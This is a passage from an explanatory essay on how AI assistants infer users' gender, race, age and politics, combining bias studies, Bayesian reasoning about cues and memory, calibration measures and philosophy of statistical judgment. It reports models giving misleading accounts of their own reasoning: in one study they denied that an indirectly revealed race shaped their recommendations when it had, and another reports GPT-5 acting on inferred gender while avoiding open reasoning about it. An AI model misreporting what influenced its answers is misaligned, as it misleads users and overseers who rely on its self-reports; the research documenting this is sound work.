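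Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by steering them, using the probe's weights for a chosen group as the direction. When they steered toward the group the user had stated, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77 percent of conversations despite the stereotyped topics, and in all of them for many groups. The answers also mentioned the group more often. When the steering was too strong, the answers degenerated into just the group's name.

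Steering toward "no information" failed for users who had not stated their identity, and answers to indirect questions named the stereotyped group even more often than without steering. This may be because the probe learned the "no information" class from introductions that lacked a phrase such as "I am a woman". Its weights may therefore represent the absence of such a phrase, and adding them would not cancel the effect of a stereotyped hobby.

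### Who gets misread in real chat histories

The unsolved case, where a user hasn't stated their gender or age, is the usual one. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the messages that contained personal information, only 0.3 percent were mainly about the user's gender and 1.5 percent about age.

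The researchers removed messages in which users identified themselves and kept 1,057 people who still had enough text. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country. This measures what a model can extract from someone's history, not what ChatGPT itself had concluded about these people.

They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision P (how many of the people assigned to a group belong to it) with recall R (how many of the group's members the model finds):

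F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The table shows the average across groups, weighted by their size:

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simple classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The language model barely beat the simple classifier at guessing age. The published figures imply that it guessed gender correctly for roughly 76 percent of people, while always answering "male" would have been correct for 66 percent. It did much better at guessing country, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the histories still contained place names, which would make this far easier.

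Most of the errors affected particular groups. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only about 57 of the 697 men for women. It correctly identified 75 percent of the Nigerians and 53 percent of the Pakistanis. When it named a country outside those four countries, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91 percent of the time. It placed each of the 59 people aged 45 or over in a younger bracket or otherwise failed to identify their age group.

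Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that people who ask about technical subjects are men, that technically skilled people live in the West, that fluent English speakers are American, and that people with contemporary interests are young. For example, the model guessed "male" when users asked about Linux or finance, and it put users over 45 who discussed 3D modeling software in a younger bracket. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its guess, but these assumptions fit the errors. The explanations are also the main evidence that women in technical roles fare worst, because the survey of these volunteers didn't record their occupations.

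Part of the imbalance would arise even without prejudice. When the evidence is weak, guessing the larger group is right most often, but the errors then fall on the smaller group. A better average score can therefore hide worse treatment of people who don't fit the pattern. MirageBench found fewer over-inferences about people who defied expectations, but it counted unsupported claims rather than wrong guesses. The prompt also made the problem worse by allowing only "Male" or "Female", with no way for the model to decline.

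### What models guess when there is nothing to go on

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, took the cues away altogether. They gave 18 models 212 questions such as "How do I improve my credit score?" and asked who had written each one. For every trait they calculated

response rate = questions for which the model named a group ÷ all questions.

The ideal rate of guessing is zero, since the questions contain no evidence about the writer. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a group almost every time. The models typically imagined a White, well-off, educated man in a city. GPT-4.1 mini guessed "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, which guessed less often, chose "female" slightly more than "male". When models guessed "female", they often cited caregiving, planning or an empathetic tone. They frequently gave no reason for "male" except that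 it was statistically common.

The high rates are largely due to the instructions, which told each model to decide on the best option and listed two for each trait, neither of them "unknown". When Panda and colleagues changed the prompt to forbid assumptions and require "Unknown" where there were no clear clues, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though guesses about education persisted more often. The high rates therefore don't show that assistants constantly form beliefs about people who ask neutral questions.

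When pushed to choose, Llama 3.3 70B, the model in Zaman and Garimella's study, guessed "male" for 105 of these questions and "female" for 64. It may therefore have guessed wrong about some women because it defaulted to "male", not because it misinterpreted something they wrote. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess, even when the first prompt pushed it to choose.

Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guesses affect ordinary answers. For three of the models, they compared the answer to a question when the user's gender wasn't stated with the answers when it was. The answer without a stated gender was slightly closer in meaning to the one for the gender the model had guessed. This could be a sign of silent personalization, but it could also come from the topic of the question. If a model associates caregiving with women, its usual answer about caregiving may resemble its answer to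 a woman even if it assumes nothing about the person asking.

### How guesses change recommendations

Experiments that change one cue and leave the request alone give more direct evidence. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 requests for university or neighborhood recommendations. In some requests, the user stated their race. In others, the user revealed it indirectly, through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The rest contained no cue.

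For each answer, the researchers looked up the population of the recommended places and calculated the average share of people from the user's group:

mean share = average of (people of the user's race in a place ÷ all people there).

Stating a race strongly changed the recommendations. Indirect references to race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. This matters for users' expectations because someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is plausibly asking the model to consider race, while someone who mentions their volunteer work may only be describing their experience.

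The researchers then had the user ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When the cue had been indirect, the models said yes at most 7.7 percent of the time. Their denials were often misleading. The neighborhoods that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended to Black users were on average 11 percent Black when the request contained no cue, 18 percent when the user had revealed their race but the model denied considering it, and 47 percent when the model admitted it. Kantharuban and colleagues report the same pattern across models, though its size varied greatly. For GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users, the average Black share was 11.18 percent after a denial and 11.17 percent without a cue, so those denials were about right.

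Users who gave no cue about their race received much the same suggestions as White users, so a White student lost little by not mentioning race. A Black student who would welcome historically Black colleges on the list had to mention race to get them. An assistant that ignores every indirect cue would avoid some stereotyping but would still default to the suggestions White users get.

The cue can come from memory, stored long before the request. In another experiment, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put one line about the user's sport in the system prompt, as a product with memory might, and had the user ask which of two jobs would suit them, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. The sport affected GPT-5's recommendations, but the paper is unclear about how much. When the sport was one the probes had linked to men, GPT-5 recommended the male job 83 percent of the time. For sports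 linked to women, it recommended the male job 62.5 percent of the time, according to the paper's text. The paper's chart, however, is described as showing stereotypical recommendations, which would make 62.5 percent the share of female jobs and the effect much larger.

When users instead wrote "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98 percent of these requests and asked for more context. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the model avoids reasoning openly about gender but acts on gender it has inferred. That is plausible, but they couldn't probe GPT-5 because its weights are private. A sport might also suggest a job for other reasons, such as strength or enjoying teamwork. The prompt also told the model to choose one of the two jobs and give no explanation, whereas in normal use it could ask what the person enjoys doing.

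Political views can have a similar effect. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of US Republican or Democratic voters, on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programs, without naming a party. They supplied the opinions through memory or through custom instructions, a text box in which users describe themselves. When the Republican user with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT's list included border security and church programs. Its list for the Democratic user included climate action and human rights, neither of which had appeared in the four opinions.

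The evidence is thin. The study used three accounts and eight questions, and mostly collected one answer to each question under each condition, so two answers can differ by chance. Its measure of word overlap also doesn't separate the parties. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between Republican answers with memory and Republican answers with custom instructions was 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers with memory. The choice of news and scientific stories showed no political pattern.

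### What OpenAI has measured with names

The largest test of this kind is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). Because ChatGPT's memory may hold a user's name, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. A language model then judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. One prompt was a request for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects to Ashley and engineering projects to Anthony would count as reinforcing a harmful stereotype.

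Such a difference can also arise by chance, so the researchers subtracted the cases that went the other way:

net rate = share of pairs that follow the stereotype − share that reverse it.

For gender, the rate was below 0.1 percent across random English prompts. It was higher when users asked for a story, at over 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and under 1 percent for the others. The answers to men's and women's names didn't differ significantly in quality. The bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in models after the later stages of training than before them.

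These low rates are compatible with the larger effects that Kantharuban and colleagues found. Eloundou and colleagues averaged over everyday requests, including many where a name couldn't affect the answer, and counted only differences that a judge considered harmful. They changed only the name, so their test can't detect whether an assistant reacts to a user's hobbies or writing style. The test covered two genders and four racial groups, and the automated judge agreed with people less closely on race than on gender.

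OpenAI still ran a version of the test on GPT-5.6 in 2026. The user now gives a name in the first message and then makes one of more than 600 requests, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o judges the answers. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use, because it considers the requests about ten times harder than usual ones. That estimate could be too low if newer models have developed biases on requests that GPT-4o mini handled well. The test compares only male and female names, so it no longer covers race.

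### Non-binary and transgender users

Most of these tests can't measure how often assistants misgender non-binary people, because they have no non-binary category. Zaman and Garimella recruited their volunteers through a platform that recorded only men and women. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, the prompts in *DAIQ* and both versions of OpenAI's name test also use only two genders. Such tests either leave non-binary people out or count them as men or women, and may then score a guess that misgenders them as correct.

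Neplenbroek and colleagues included users who introduced themselves as non-binary. They found no stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits for this group, so they couldn't test whether a model ever infers that someone is non-binary. Instead, they tested whether a model still represents these users as non-binary after they mention things stereotypically associated with men or women. In Gemma, the probe identified them as non-binary no more than 39 percent of the time after such conversations.

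None of the studies examines transgender users separately. A test that groups a trans woman who says she is a woman with other women classifies her correctly, but she may face errors that these tests don't measure. An old chat, a receipt in her email or a profile imported from another assistant may contain her former name, and name tests measure how strongly a model reacts to that kind of cue. Neplenbroek and colleagues' clash condition comes closest to testing for such errors because it pairs a stated gender with contrary evidence, but it uses hobbies and tastes rather than a former name or medical history.

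Zaman and Garimella list "algorithmic misgendering" among the harms of wrong inferences. Neither they nor the other researchers measured how much it harms people, but some of the harms are easy to foresee. A user may find it hurtful, especially if the assistant repeats the mistake after they have told it their gender. If the assistant uses the wrong pronouns in a biography or cover letter, other people will read them, and the user may have to correct the document or explain themselves to an employer. A former name in that document could reveal, without the user's consent, that they are transgender.

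Correcting the assistant also requires the user to disclose something they might prefer to keep private, and the correction may not last. By default, Claude doesn't save gender identity to memory, which protects users who don't want a record of it. But the hobbies, job and name that led to the wrong guess may remain in memory, and the model can make the same guess from them in the next chat.

In English, an assistant can avoid many of these mistakes by addressing the user as "you" and leaving gender out. This is harder in Spanish, where even "you're ready" is normally *estás listo* to a man and *estás lista* to a woman. An assistant that doesn't know the user's gender has to rephrase the sentence, ask, or choose a form that may be wrong.

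## How confident should a belief based on a few cues be?

When a user asks in Spanish for a knitting pattern and the assistant replies *estás lista*, it treats the user as a woman. How good that guess is depends on how many of the service's users are women, and on how much more often women ask about knitting than men do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two:

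odds of "woman" after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | woman) ÷ P(cue | man).

The odds before the cue come from the base rate. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the cue favors one answer over the other.

Suppose that 6 percent of the women on a service ask about knitting and 2 percent of the men do. The likelihood ratio is 3. If the service has as many women as men, the odds that a user who asks about knitting is a woman are 3:1, up from 1:1 before the question, which is a probability of 75 percent. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 60 women and 20 men would ask. An assistant that addresses all 80 as women is wrong about the 20 men, or one in four of the users who ask.

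On a service where 70 percent of users are men, 18 women and 14 men in every 1,000 users ask about knitting, so the same guess, that a user who asks is a woman, is right only 56 percent of the time. The cue still triples the odds that the user is a woman, but those odds start lower. A language model has little information about the starting odds, because its training text links knitting with women but doesn't record who uses a particular product.

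### A second cue may add very little

Now the same user asks about sewing. Suppose sewing is also three times as common among women as among men. Multiplying the odds by 3 again gives 9:1, or a 90 percent probability that the user is a woman.

That step assumes that the two cues are independent within each group, so that men who knit are no more likely to sew than other men. But people who knit often sew as well, so the ratio for sewing should be calculated among knitters only. If 60 percent of women who ask about knitting also ask about sewing, and 50 percent of men who ask about knitting do, the ratio is 1.2. The odds that the user is a woman become 3.6:1, a probability of 78 percent.

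| What the assistant knows | Probability of "woman", equal numbers (%) | Probability of "woman", 70 percent men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 30 |
| Knitting | 75 | 56 |
| Knitting and sewing, treated as independent | 90 | 79 |
| Knitting and sewing, ratio 1.2 | 78 | 61 |

Most cues fall somewhere between independent evidence and pure repetition. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates whether a system is conscious, illustrates the same problem with newspapers. Two newspapers that base their stories on one wire report are better evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but worse than two newspapers with their own reporters.

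Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65 percent of the time. They measured evidence by the logarithm of the odds, because independent evidence adds up on that scale. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated. They count as 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and as less than 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6. Exact copies count as one report, however many there are.

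### How memory turns one remark into several

Suppose a user mentions once that they are knitting a blanket for a friend's baby. A memory system might store this as "User knits", "User enjoys textile crafts" and "User likes making gifts by hand". If a model later treats these as three independent cues that the user is a woman, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, it will go from even odds to 27:1, or 96 percent, when the single remark justified only 3:1, or 75 percent.

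Real memories have room for this error. The 2,050 ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues examined came from only 1,058 conversations, so a conversation that produced any entry produced about two on average. A stored inference can also come back as evidence for itself. If the assistant saves "User is probably a woman" because of the knitting, and later reads that entry next to "User knits", it counts the knitting twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training that reduced this kind of amplification in a simulation. (A later section covers training.)

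Several experiments suggest that models do make the mistake, though the experiments used news reports and web documents rather than memories of a user. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models 80 false claims about invented people. When three outlets instead of one carried an identical report, the share of claims that Llama 3.2 accepted rose from 6 to 71 percent, and the share that phi4 accepted rose from 21 to 90 percent. Both are small models. Telling them that the reports were reprints of a single story made no significant difference.

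Without a note about where the reports came from, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 76 percent of the claims when the three reports were identical and all of them when the wording differed. When a note explained that the identical reports were copies, it rejected or declined to judge all of the claims. When a note explained that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36 percent. Assistants' memory systems usually reword what they store, which makes copies of one remark look like separate pieces of evidence.

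Dividing a text into more pieces can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four records from separate sources into one caused the opposite error, reducing the evidence's influence by 9 to 32 points.

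*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetitions heavily. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined related reports almost perfectly, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, gave three copies 2.9 times the weight of one. But the prompts stated which reports shared a source and supplied every probability needed for the calculation. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 32 percent of cases and Sol in 44 percent. These lower scores are partly due to missing information, since the exact answer depended on numbers the models no longer had. An assistant reading its memory doesn't have those numbers either, and it may not know which entries came from the same remark.

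Telling a model to count each source once only partly helps. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but worsened them by about as much when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol, which were already right without it, became less accurate whenever the reports were partly or fully independent.

A similar rule for memory would discard useful evidence. If a user asks about knitting in March and again in October, the second question adds little evidence about their gender, because the first already showed an interest in knitting, but it considerably strengthens the belief that they knit regularly. How much evidence a repeated remark adds depends on the claim, and a system can work that out only if it keeps the date and source of each remark.

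### Cues that are not about the user

Bayes' rule also gives the wrong answer when the inputs describe the wrong people. Suppose the figures of 6 percent for women and 2 percent for men came from a survey of who knits. Some people who ask about knitting are looking for a present or helping a child with a school project. If another 2 percent of women and 2 percent of men ask on someone else's behalf, the shares become 8 and 4 percent. The ratio falls from 3 to 2, and the probability that the user is a woman falls from 75 to 67 percent.

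Pasted text is harder to allow for because it can contain very specific details about someone else. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, one participant pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool attributed a detail from it to them. It attached the wrong name to another participant based on unrelated content.

Role play can make an assistant confident in a false belief. If a user opens a story with "I'm a widow of seventy", a system that doesn't recognize the fiction will record this as a fact the user stated about themselves. On a shared account, an assistant can reach a wrong conclusion even if every cue is accurate. If a mother asks about sewing and her son asks about knitting, an assistant that multiplies the two likelihood ratios will put the probability that the user is a woman at 90 percent, even when the son is using the account.

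Another participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues objected when the tool treated a single request as a lasting pattern. She wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, includes rules meant to prevent this. They require a lasting memory to be based on something the user stated or confirmed, and to be about the right person. Under these rules, one purchase, one complaint, a single repetition or the assistant's own paraphrase never proves a stable trait.

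Those rules are stricter than Bayes' rule, under which one purchase would raise the probability a little. The strictness makes sense when a system stores plain sentences, because "User knits" can't express "slightly more likely than before". But it can miss lasting interests that begin with a single question. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of online activity and found that users kept returning to 77 percent of them. A sudden burst of activity was harder to interpret, because it could reflect a passing need or the start of a new habit. An assistant can't use the 77 percent figure to interpret a single question, because the analysis covered only interests that had already lasted for some time.

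The list of possible answers can also be incomplete. The calculation so far has allowed only "woman" and "man". Suppose that 1 percent of users are non-binary, that 4 percent of non-binary users ask about knitting, and that the remaining users are half women and half men. Of every 400 people who ask, 297 are women, 99 are men and 4 are non-binary. Adding the category makes the calculation more accurate, but an assistant that picks the most likely answer will still misgender all four non-binary users. "Non-binary" would become the most likely answer only for a hobby that was far more common among non-binary users than among women or men.

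### What calibration measures

An assistant that says "75 percent" about each of the 80 people who ask about knitting is well calibrated on the service with equal numbers, because it is right about 60 of them. On the service with more men, the same statement is too confident by 19 points. Researchers test calibration by grouping beliefs with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that turned out to be true. A reliability diagram plots the two against each other. The expected calibration error reduces the comparison to one number:

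calibration error = sum over groups of (share of beliefs in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|).

Calibration alone doesn't make a belief informative. An assistant that said "50 percent" about every user of the balanced service would be perfectly calibrated and would have learned nothing about anyone. The Brier score also takes into account how well the confidence separates true claims from false ones:

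Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. On the balanced service, saying "50 percent" about everyone who asks about knitting scores 0.25, and saying "75 percent" scores 0.19.

An assistant can do well on both measures and still be wrong about an individual user. The 75 percent figure is correct partly because the group includes the 20 men, and the guess is wrong for each of them. How sure an assistant should be before it acts on a guess also depends on how serious a mistake would be, which a later section discusses.

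### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the General User Model, a system that attaches a confidence to every belief it records. A language model takes in material such as emails or screenshots, explains what it suggests about the user, writes a claim in plain language and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. After rescaling, a wedding invitation on the screen supports "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, but "User needs to buy or rent a suit" with only 0.4. When new material arrives, the system retrieves related claims and revises their text and confidence. The tool that gave Alice's work pressure a confidence of 78 percent adapts this design.

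In the main test, 18 people each gave the system their last 200 emails and judged ten of its claims. They accepted 76 percent of the claims, including every one made with the highest confidence. The Brier score was 0.17, and most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the system is well calibrated and argue that underconfidence is better than overconfidence, because an overconfident model may treat a wrong guess about what a user wants as fact.

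The score is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who ignored the content of each claim and said "76 percent" every time would have scored about 0.18. In a second test, the system processed five people's screens for five days. The participants judged 79 percent of its claims correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for saying "50 percent" every time. Shaikh and colleagues describe these results as calibrated too, but the score doesn't support that, and the system's confidence couldn't be read as a probability.

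Some of the claims were also easy to get right. One stated that the user values their privacy, which is true of most people. The base rate for such a claim is so high that the evidence from the emails hardly matters. Participants more than once compared the system to an online personality quiz.

Merging claims can also lead to double counting. In an example from the paper, the system had claims that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing and that they sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10. Starting from even odds, two independent cues that each justify 60 percent confidence together justify 69 percent. The merged claim is also broader than either original, which would normally call for less confidence.

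One participant found that the system had taken a phishing email as a sign of the participant's own interests and given the resulting claim fairly high confidence. Most of the 18 participants came from one academic institution, and the five in the second test knew the researchers or their acquaintances. Both tests used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that is now old.

### Are newer models better calibrated about people?

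There is little direct evidence, and most of it is discouraging. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The models had to match each answer to one of these descriptions and state their confidence. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct matches (%) | Average confidence (%) |
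|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 |

The three weakest models were the worst calibrated, usually mistaking the boy's formal, hedged answer for an adult's. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. Lee also removed the three descriptions and asked for an age. Even Claude Fable 5 came within three years of the boy's real age, or gave a range that included it, in only 26 percent of those trials.

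Lee used only three texts, and the boy's was the most formal while the oldest writer's was the most casual. The results show that a model can assign very high confidence to a wrong guess about a person, but not how often this happens. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) found the same weakness in predictions of what individual people would "like" next, where models without special training assigned high confidence to their own errors.

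Asking a model to review its own inferences may make overconfidence worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on a standard test of exam questions, models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's. If the same is true of beliefs about users, a memory system should present a stored inference as somebody else's claim when asking a model to review it.

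The meaning of the number is also often unclear. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used to extract attributes reserves 0.9 and above for what the user stated explicitly or made very clear, and assigns 0.6 to 0.89 to what is "clearly implied or repeated hints". That scale grades the type of evidence, so we shouldn't expect 70 percent of the claims rated 0.7 to be true. Repeated hints also raise the score. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a system that builds a digital double of its user, defines a confidence of 0 as "no evidence". But under Bayes' rule, a claim with no evidence keeps its base rate, and a probability of 0 would mean that the claim is certainly false.

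*AI YOU Town* also has better ideas, such as treating gender and age as optional and telling the model to leave a field empty when the evidence is insufficient. It then adjusts its estimates against known cases, using a method designed to produce ranges that contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. But even a well-calibrated number can mislead users. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that they may trust a precise figure too much. Users can learn more about the basis for a belief from "You mentioned knitting once" than from "75 percent," and they can correct it more easily.

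### When users say who they are

Suppose the user who asked about knitting and sewing now writes, "I'm a man." Using Bayes' rule, the assistant can treat this as very strong evidence. If 20 percent of men write this at some point, and 0.1 percent of women type the same words in a joke or a story, the likelihood ratio is 200 to 1 in favor of "man". Even if the prior odds were 9 to 1 in favor of "woman", the probability of "man" would now be 96 percent.

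But by the same arithmetic, enough cues could outweigh what he said about himself. Five hobbies, each with a ratio of 3, multiply to 243 if treated as independent, which would change the conclusion back to "woman". Something like this happened in the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, where stereotyped topics shifted a model's picture of users who had already stated their gender.

The first mistake is treating the hobbies as independent, because a man who knits is more likely than other men to sew, embroider and crochet. But better arithmetic wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the statistics behind the cues depend on what people say about themselves. To find out that 6 percent of women ask about knitting, somebody has to know which users are women, and in practice that means asking them. The knitting cue is therefore a prediction of what this user would say if asked. Once he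 has answered, the prediction is no longer needed, and the knitting shows only that he is a man who is interested in it.

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which is a further reason to believe what users say about it. A hobby, a voice or a former name can't show that they are wrong. This also applies to non-binary users, whom such cues would almost never identify. An assistant that keeps a 5 percent doubt after a user states their gender, and lets later cues add to it, is mistakenly treating the statement as a claim that those cues could disprove.

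This authority doesn't extend to everything users say about themselves. Someone who claims to be a doctor may not be one, and a 15-year-old has a motive to claim to be 18 when a service is for adults. People can also misjudge their own patience or skill at chess. In these cases, the user's statement is strong evidence, but other evidence can also count for or against it.

When a message includes a statement of identity such as "I'm a man", an assistant can reasonably doubt whether the user was speaking about themselves. The statement may be a line of dialogue, part of a pasted message or a remark by someone else on the same account. The surrounding conversation usually makes this clear, and if it doesn't, the assistant can ask. The user's fondness for knitting is not a reason to doubt the statement.

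## Is it wrong to judge a person by accurate group statistics?

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was the club's first Black member and still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black men. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, uses the case to ask what the woman did wrong, since the statistics seemed to support her guess that he was an attendant.

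Part of the answer is that the woman overlooked evidence. Franklin wore a suit, and by his account every attendant was in uniform. If 38 of the 40 Black men in a building are attendants, a Black man there has a 95 percent chance of being one. But if all 38 wear uniforms, the chance that a Black man in a suit is an attendant is close to zero. In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger also doubts that the woman's evidence justified much confidence.

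Enoch and Spectre give a clearer example in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. At a party where almost all the catering staff are non-white, a guest assumes that the only non-white guest is staff and asks them for a drink. If clothing doesn't show who is staff, the assumption was likely to be right, but many people would still say that it wronged the guest.

### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler first shows that ignoring base rates leads to errors. In an exercise from a CIA handbook, a pilot identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian. The pilot is right 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the jets in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 jets, the pilot would correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. Only 12 of the 29 jets identified as Cambodian would be Cambodian, so the chance that this one is Cambodian is 41 percent. Most people put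 it well above 50 percent.

Someone who judged people by accurate group statistics would treat members of two races differently whenever a trait was more common in one of them, but ignoring those statistics would mean discarding information. Gendler concludes that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable."

The dilemma is less severe when people have time to think. Gendler describes experiments in which people accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighborhoods, but many rejected the same figures after learning that the risk was correlated with race. Gendler allows that a person could take the figures into account and still decide, without reasoning badly, that charging more would be unfair.

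Automatic associations are harder to set aside, and they can be mistaken for statistics. Gendler introduces Franklin as the historian who wrote *From Slavery to Freedom* before mentioning his race, and bets that most readers will already have assumed he was Black. They would be right, but the base rate doesn't support the inference, since as far as Gendler could tell, none of the seven writers on one list of the best books about slavery was of African descent.

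*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies that people can avoid these problems by arranging their surroundings so that associations they have absorbed stay inactive. An assistant's developers can do something similar by keeping the entry about knitting out of the prompt when the user asks for career advice.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter named Spencer who cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average than White diners, and concludes that the Black diner at his table will tip badly. Basu supposes that Spencer has read the studies correctly and bears no ill will, and argues that he wrongs the diner anyway. In another case, a security guard believes that a shopper named Jada has stolen her purse, but dislikes his employer too much to stop her. Nothing happens to Jada, yet Basu thinks the guard wrongs her,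 because we care what other people believe about us.

Spencer's evidence is weaker than he thinks. Black diners' average tip could be lower because a minority left very little, even if most tipped as much as most White diners. But Basu's argument requires only one case where the evidence is good.

*Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) defends the general claim that one person can wrong another by what they believe, apart from anything the belief leads to ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). In the paper's example, someone with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception with wine that another guest spilled on their sleeve, and their spouse concludes that they have been drinking. The spouse could apologize for not asking first, or for letting the suspicion show. Basu and Schroeder say that neither apology would be enough if the spouse still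 held the belief.

These examples all involve unflattering beliefs, but *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and even if it isn't negative. That argument could apply to a guess about gender, which usually isn't insulting.

### Moral encroachment

Basu and Schroeder argue that if the spouse's belief met every standard of good reasoning, it would be odd to owe an apology for it. They conclude that a belief that wrongs someone must also be unjustified. But the smell of wine would normally be good evidence of drinking. They resolve this with moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence when more is morally at stake. The smell might justify believing that a stranger had been drinking, but not that a spouse had relapsed.

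Bolinger applies a similar idea to what she calls acceptance. To accept a claim is to stop treating its falsehood as a real possibility. People have to do this all the time. Someone who stops for groceries on the way home takes it for granted that the store hasn't burned down. Bolinger's test compares what it would be best to do at the claim's current probability, p, with what it would be best to do if the claim were certain. A probability is high enough for acceptance only if

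best action at probability p = best action at probability 1.

If the woman at the club were certain that Franklin was an attendant, she would do best to hand him her coat check. If he is only likely to be one, she should wait for someone in uniform, because getting her coat a little sooner isn't worth the risk of insulting a member. Since certainty would change what she should do, she shouldn't treat it as settled that he is an attendant.

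Bolinger also counts the cumulative harm of these insults, even if a single one may seem minor. Many people take race as a sign of low status, so the same people face this mistake repeatedly, which limits their opportunities. Each person who makes the inference adds to that harm.

Bolinger's test permits some guesses. A member who wants a drink may walk toward a man who looks like an attendant if the member knows that all attendants wear nameplates, so any mistake will be obvious before either of them speaks. If Franklin had come to a costume party dressed as an attendant, he could hardly complain about being mistaken for one, because he chose the signal. Likewise, users choose to signal their gender when they put their pronouns in a profile, but not when they ask about knitting.

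### What a statistic leaves out

Other philosophers think the problem lies in the kind of evidence. Suppose the organizers of an event sell 25 tickets and count 500 people in the stands. The chance that Alfred, one of the 500, didn't pay is 95 percent. A civil court only has to find a claim more likely than not, yet fining Alfred on this basis seems unfair. It also seems unfair to hold a company liable for a bus accident just because it owns 90 percent of the buses in town. But if two companies each owned half the buses, the word of a witness who is right 80 percent of the time would seem to be enough to hold the company she identified liable.

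One explanation, which Bolinger discusses, is that the figure of 95 percent would be the same whether or not Alfred had paid, while a witness would probably have said something different if the bus had belonged to the other company. Another is that a mistake by the witness would need an explanation, such as poor light, but Alfred's having paid would not, since 25 people did.

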